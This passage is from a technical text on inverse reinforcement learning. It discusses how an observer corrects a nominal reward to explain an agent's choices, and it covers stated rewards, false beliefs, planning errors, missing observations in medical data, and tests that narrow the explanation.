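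Many errors about people fit neither description. Someone who dislikes crowds will dislike the city center, the train and the market, so an observer who doesn't know this will make related errors with the same sign. The transplant patient's rewards before surgery probably also share a cause, living with the disease. An observer who suspects such a cause should add it to the model as a feature and correct its weight. Correcting the reward for each situation separately would count the same mistake several times, much as splitting a state does.

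### A stated reward as evidence

Sometimes the nominal reward comes from the agent's own statement about what it wants, or from a designer's instructions to a machine. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat such a stated reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that designers choose a reward that leads to good behavior in the particular environments they have in mind. In their model, the probability of the stated reward, given the intended one, grows exponentially with the return, measured by the intended reward, of the behavior that the stated reward produces in those environments.

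The observer should put more trust in the entries that mattered to the choice the agent was making when it stated its reward. Suppose that, while choosing between City and a farm, the agent stated a reward of 1 for City and 0 for everything else. That statement led to the right choice as long as the agent preferred City to the farm, but it is not evidence about Country, which was not an option. If the agent later moves to Country, the observer would naturally infer that Country is better than the statement implied.

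The unweighted L1 norm treats Country's 0 and City's 1 as equally credible, so it cannot favor this inference. The observer could express the inference by giving Country's reward a weight of 0.1, which makes raising that reward by 1 the only minimal correction. Inverse reward design gives a reason for such a weight, based on where the statement was tested.

### False beliefs

Suppose the agent has the nominal reward but thinks that someone has swapped the road signs at Home. It takes the road marked "Country" because it wants to live in City. Any correction to its reward would be a mistake. This road is the better choice even if the agent thinks the swap is only slightly more likely than not.

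Ghatrani explains behavior through the transition probabilities instead of the rewards. This is harder to compute because the unknown probabilities multiply the unknown values, so the problem is not a linear program. In her experiments on random decision processes, a method that solves a series of linear approximations was faster and found better solutions than another heuristic and an exact global method.

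Changing the transition probabilities cannot explain every behavior. In one of Ghatrani's two-state examples, action a has reward 1 and action b has reward 0 in both states, and no transition probabilities make it optimal to always choose b. A reward correction can explain this behavior or any other, so finding a correction is not evidence against the agent having a false belief about the transitions. Ghatrani notes that the inverse problem becomes trivial if rewards and transitions can both vary.

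Differences in medical advice can come from different rewards or different beliefs. Buch infers rewards from breast cancer screening policies. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended a mammogram every year from age 40, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended one every two years from 50 to 74. Many combinations of rewards fit the same policy, so Buch chooses the one that gives that policy the largest lead over the next-best policy. The two recommendations then imply different rewards. However, two organizations that cared equally about patients could also disagree because they had different estimates of how fast the disease progresses or how often the test is wrong.

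### Planning errors

An agent may know what it wants and where each road goes but still choose badly. If the agent looks only one step ahead, both moves from Home give a reward of 0, so the nominal reward needs no correction. The nominal reward also needs no correction if the agent always picks the worst action available, since moving to Country is the worst policy under that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalize this point. They describe an agent as a reward together with a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into policies. Behavior reveals only the policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behavior alone cannot identify the reward.

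The simplest pair of planner and reward that fits an agent's behavior may not be the right one. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that certain absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. One combines a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero everywhere. Another takes a rational planner and its reward and reverses both, so that the agent dislikes everything it seems to pursue and chooses the worst actions for avoiding it. A description of a real person, with particular biases and wishes, is likely to be more complicated than these.

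Minimal correction avoids the argument by assuming that the agent is fully rational, so the observer has to find only the reward. The nominal reward adds an assumption beyond simplicity, and it can rule out the reversed pair if the observer is confident that people like City. But an observer who assumes full rationality attributes every planning error to the agent's tastes. Allowing some regret allows for small planning errors but doesn't identify which kind the agent made. An agent that looks only one step ahead has a regret of 9, the same as an agent that truly prefers Country.

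### Information the observer lacks

The agent may also have seen something that the observer did not. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example. Doctors correctly give treatment A to the 25 percent of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, B looks better and a quarter of the decisions look like mistakes. The exact correction program would assign the two treatments equal value, since doctors use both.

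Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted almost optimally and ask how much missing information it would take to explain their actions. They pose this as the smallest change to the recorded observations. In practice, they represent the missing information by a change to the reward that can differ from one episode to the next. The method has two stages:

1. Fit one reward to all episodes, using only the recorded observations.
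2. Freeze that reward and add the smallest changes, separately for each episode, that explain the remaining actions.

Each change raises or lowers the reward of an action near certain points in the observation space. The size of the changes is their L1 norm, counted once per episode regardless of how many decisions they affect. The fitted reward therefore serves as the nominal reward, and each episode gets its own approximate L1 correction.

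The researchers tested the method on three navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy for a brain tumor, and hospital records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. They generated 500 expert trajectories for each simulated environment. In the navigation tasks, the expert knew which way to turn at one or two junctions, but the observer saw only the expert's position. In the medical tasks, the researchers hid some of the recorded variables.

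| Task | What the observer lacks or sees | Accuracy, shared reward | Accuracy, with changes | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, for one junction | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, for two junctions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacks two facts, for two junctions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumor | Sees all but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
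| Tumor | Sees time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumor | Sees time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Sees all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Sees time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Sees time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Accuracy is the share of the expert's actions that the method reproduced. For navigation, it covers only the areas around the junctions, because the shared reward was almost always right elsewhere.

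The higher accuracy is not strong evidence by itself, because the method fits the changes to the same actions it then reproduces. The sizes of the changes are more informative. They grew with the number of hidden facts, not the number of junctions. In the intensive care data, adding weak predictors barely affected the size, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half. The changes also appeared where they should, near the junctions and at the times when the shared reward predicted chemotherapy badly.

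The change still has a size of 5.63 when every recorded intensive care variable is included. Doctors might have relied on something they saw at the bedside, but they might also have had different priorities from one another or made mistakes. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation depends on trusting the experts more than the records. Their method is mathematically close to minimal reward correction, but they attribute the change to something the observer could not see, while Erkin and colleagues would attribute it to something the patient wanted.

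A similar group took a third approach to low blood pressure in intensive care. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the near-optimal behavior of experts to estimate how the environment responds to each action.

### Narrowing down the explanation

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by putting bounds on the corrected rewards. If they know that the agent's reward for City is at least 0.7, then c is at least 0.7 in every minimal L1 correction, and none of these corrections predicts a strict preference for the third town. The bound has to come from something other than the observed choice, as the ceiling on quality-adjusted days does.

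Further choices can also narrow the range of c. If the agent passes up the third town and goes to Country, the remaining minimal L1 corrections have c between 0.7 and 1, and if it goes to the third town, they have c between 0 and 0.7. By offering towns with known rewards, each chosen to halve the remaining range, the observer could find c to within 0.001 after ten choices.

This works less well under the L-infinity norm. If the agent passes up the third town, the program can account for that by lowering the town's rewards, with no change above 0.45. If the agent goes there, no further change is needed. City and Country keep the same corrected rewards either way, so the observer learns nothing about them from the choice.

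Repeated choices from Home can also make an observer confident in the wrong explanation. An agent who goes to Country to keep a promise, worth 9 on arrival, will pass up every new town that gives a reward of less than 1 per step. The L1 observer will conclude that c is almost 1 and that the agent loves living in Country. To discover the mistake, the observer has to change the environment, for example by letting an agent that already lives in one of the towns move to the third.

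| Explanation | At Home, third town on offer | In Country, may move to the third town | In City, may move to the third town |
|---|---|---|---|
| City pays 0 | Third town | Leaves | Leaves |
| Country pays 1 | Country | Stays | Stays |
| L-infinity correction | Third town | Leaves | Leaves |
| Promise worth 9 on arrival | Country | Leaves | Stays |
| Nominal reward, agent thinks the signs are swapped | Country | Leaves | Stays |

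These tests distinguish the promise from a liking for Country, but not from a false belief about the signs. The observer could rule out the false belief by telling the agent which road is which. Adding a third town with a reward of 0.3 would distinguish the agent whose reward for City is 0 from the one with the L-infinity correction, since only the first would move there from Home. All such tests depend on the agent's reward staying the same across environments. If no single reward with an acceptably small correction fits the agent's behavior in all of them, the observer has reason to doubt the model's assumptions about the agent's beliefs or planning.

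When no further observation is possible, the observer can at least report all the minimal corrections. In the two-town example, the observer would report under L1 that both towns have the same reward, between 0 and 1, and that the moves have not changed. Two linear programs give the range of a particular prediction across these corrections. Country's lead over the third town is between −6.3 and 2.7, so the L1 corrections do not determine which one the agent will choose. If the third town's reward were 1.2, all of them would imply that the agent goes there.

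The set of minimal corrections leaves out explanations that require larger corrections. If the observer accepts total changes up to 10 percent above the minimum, the reward for the move to Country can rise by at most 0.11. The promise requires a rise of 9, so it appears in the report only if the observer accepts corrections nine times the minimum size.
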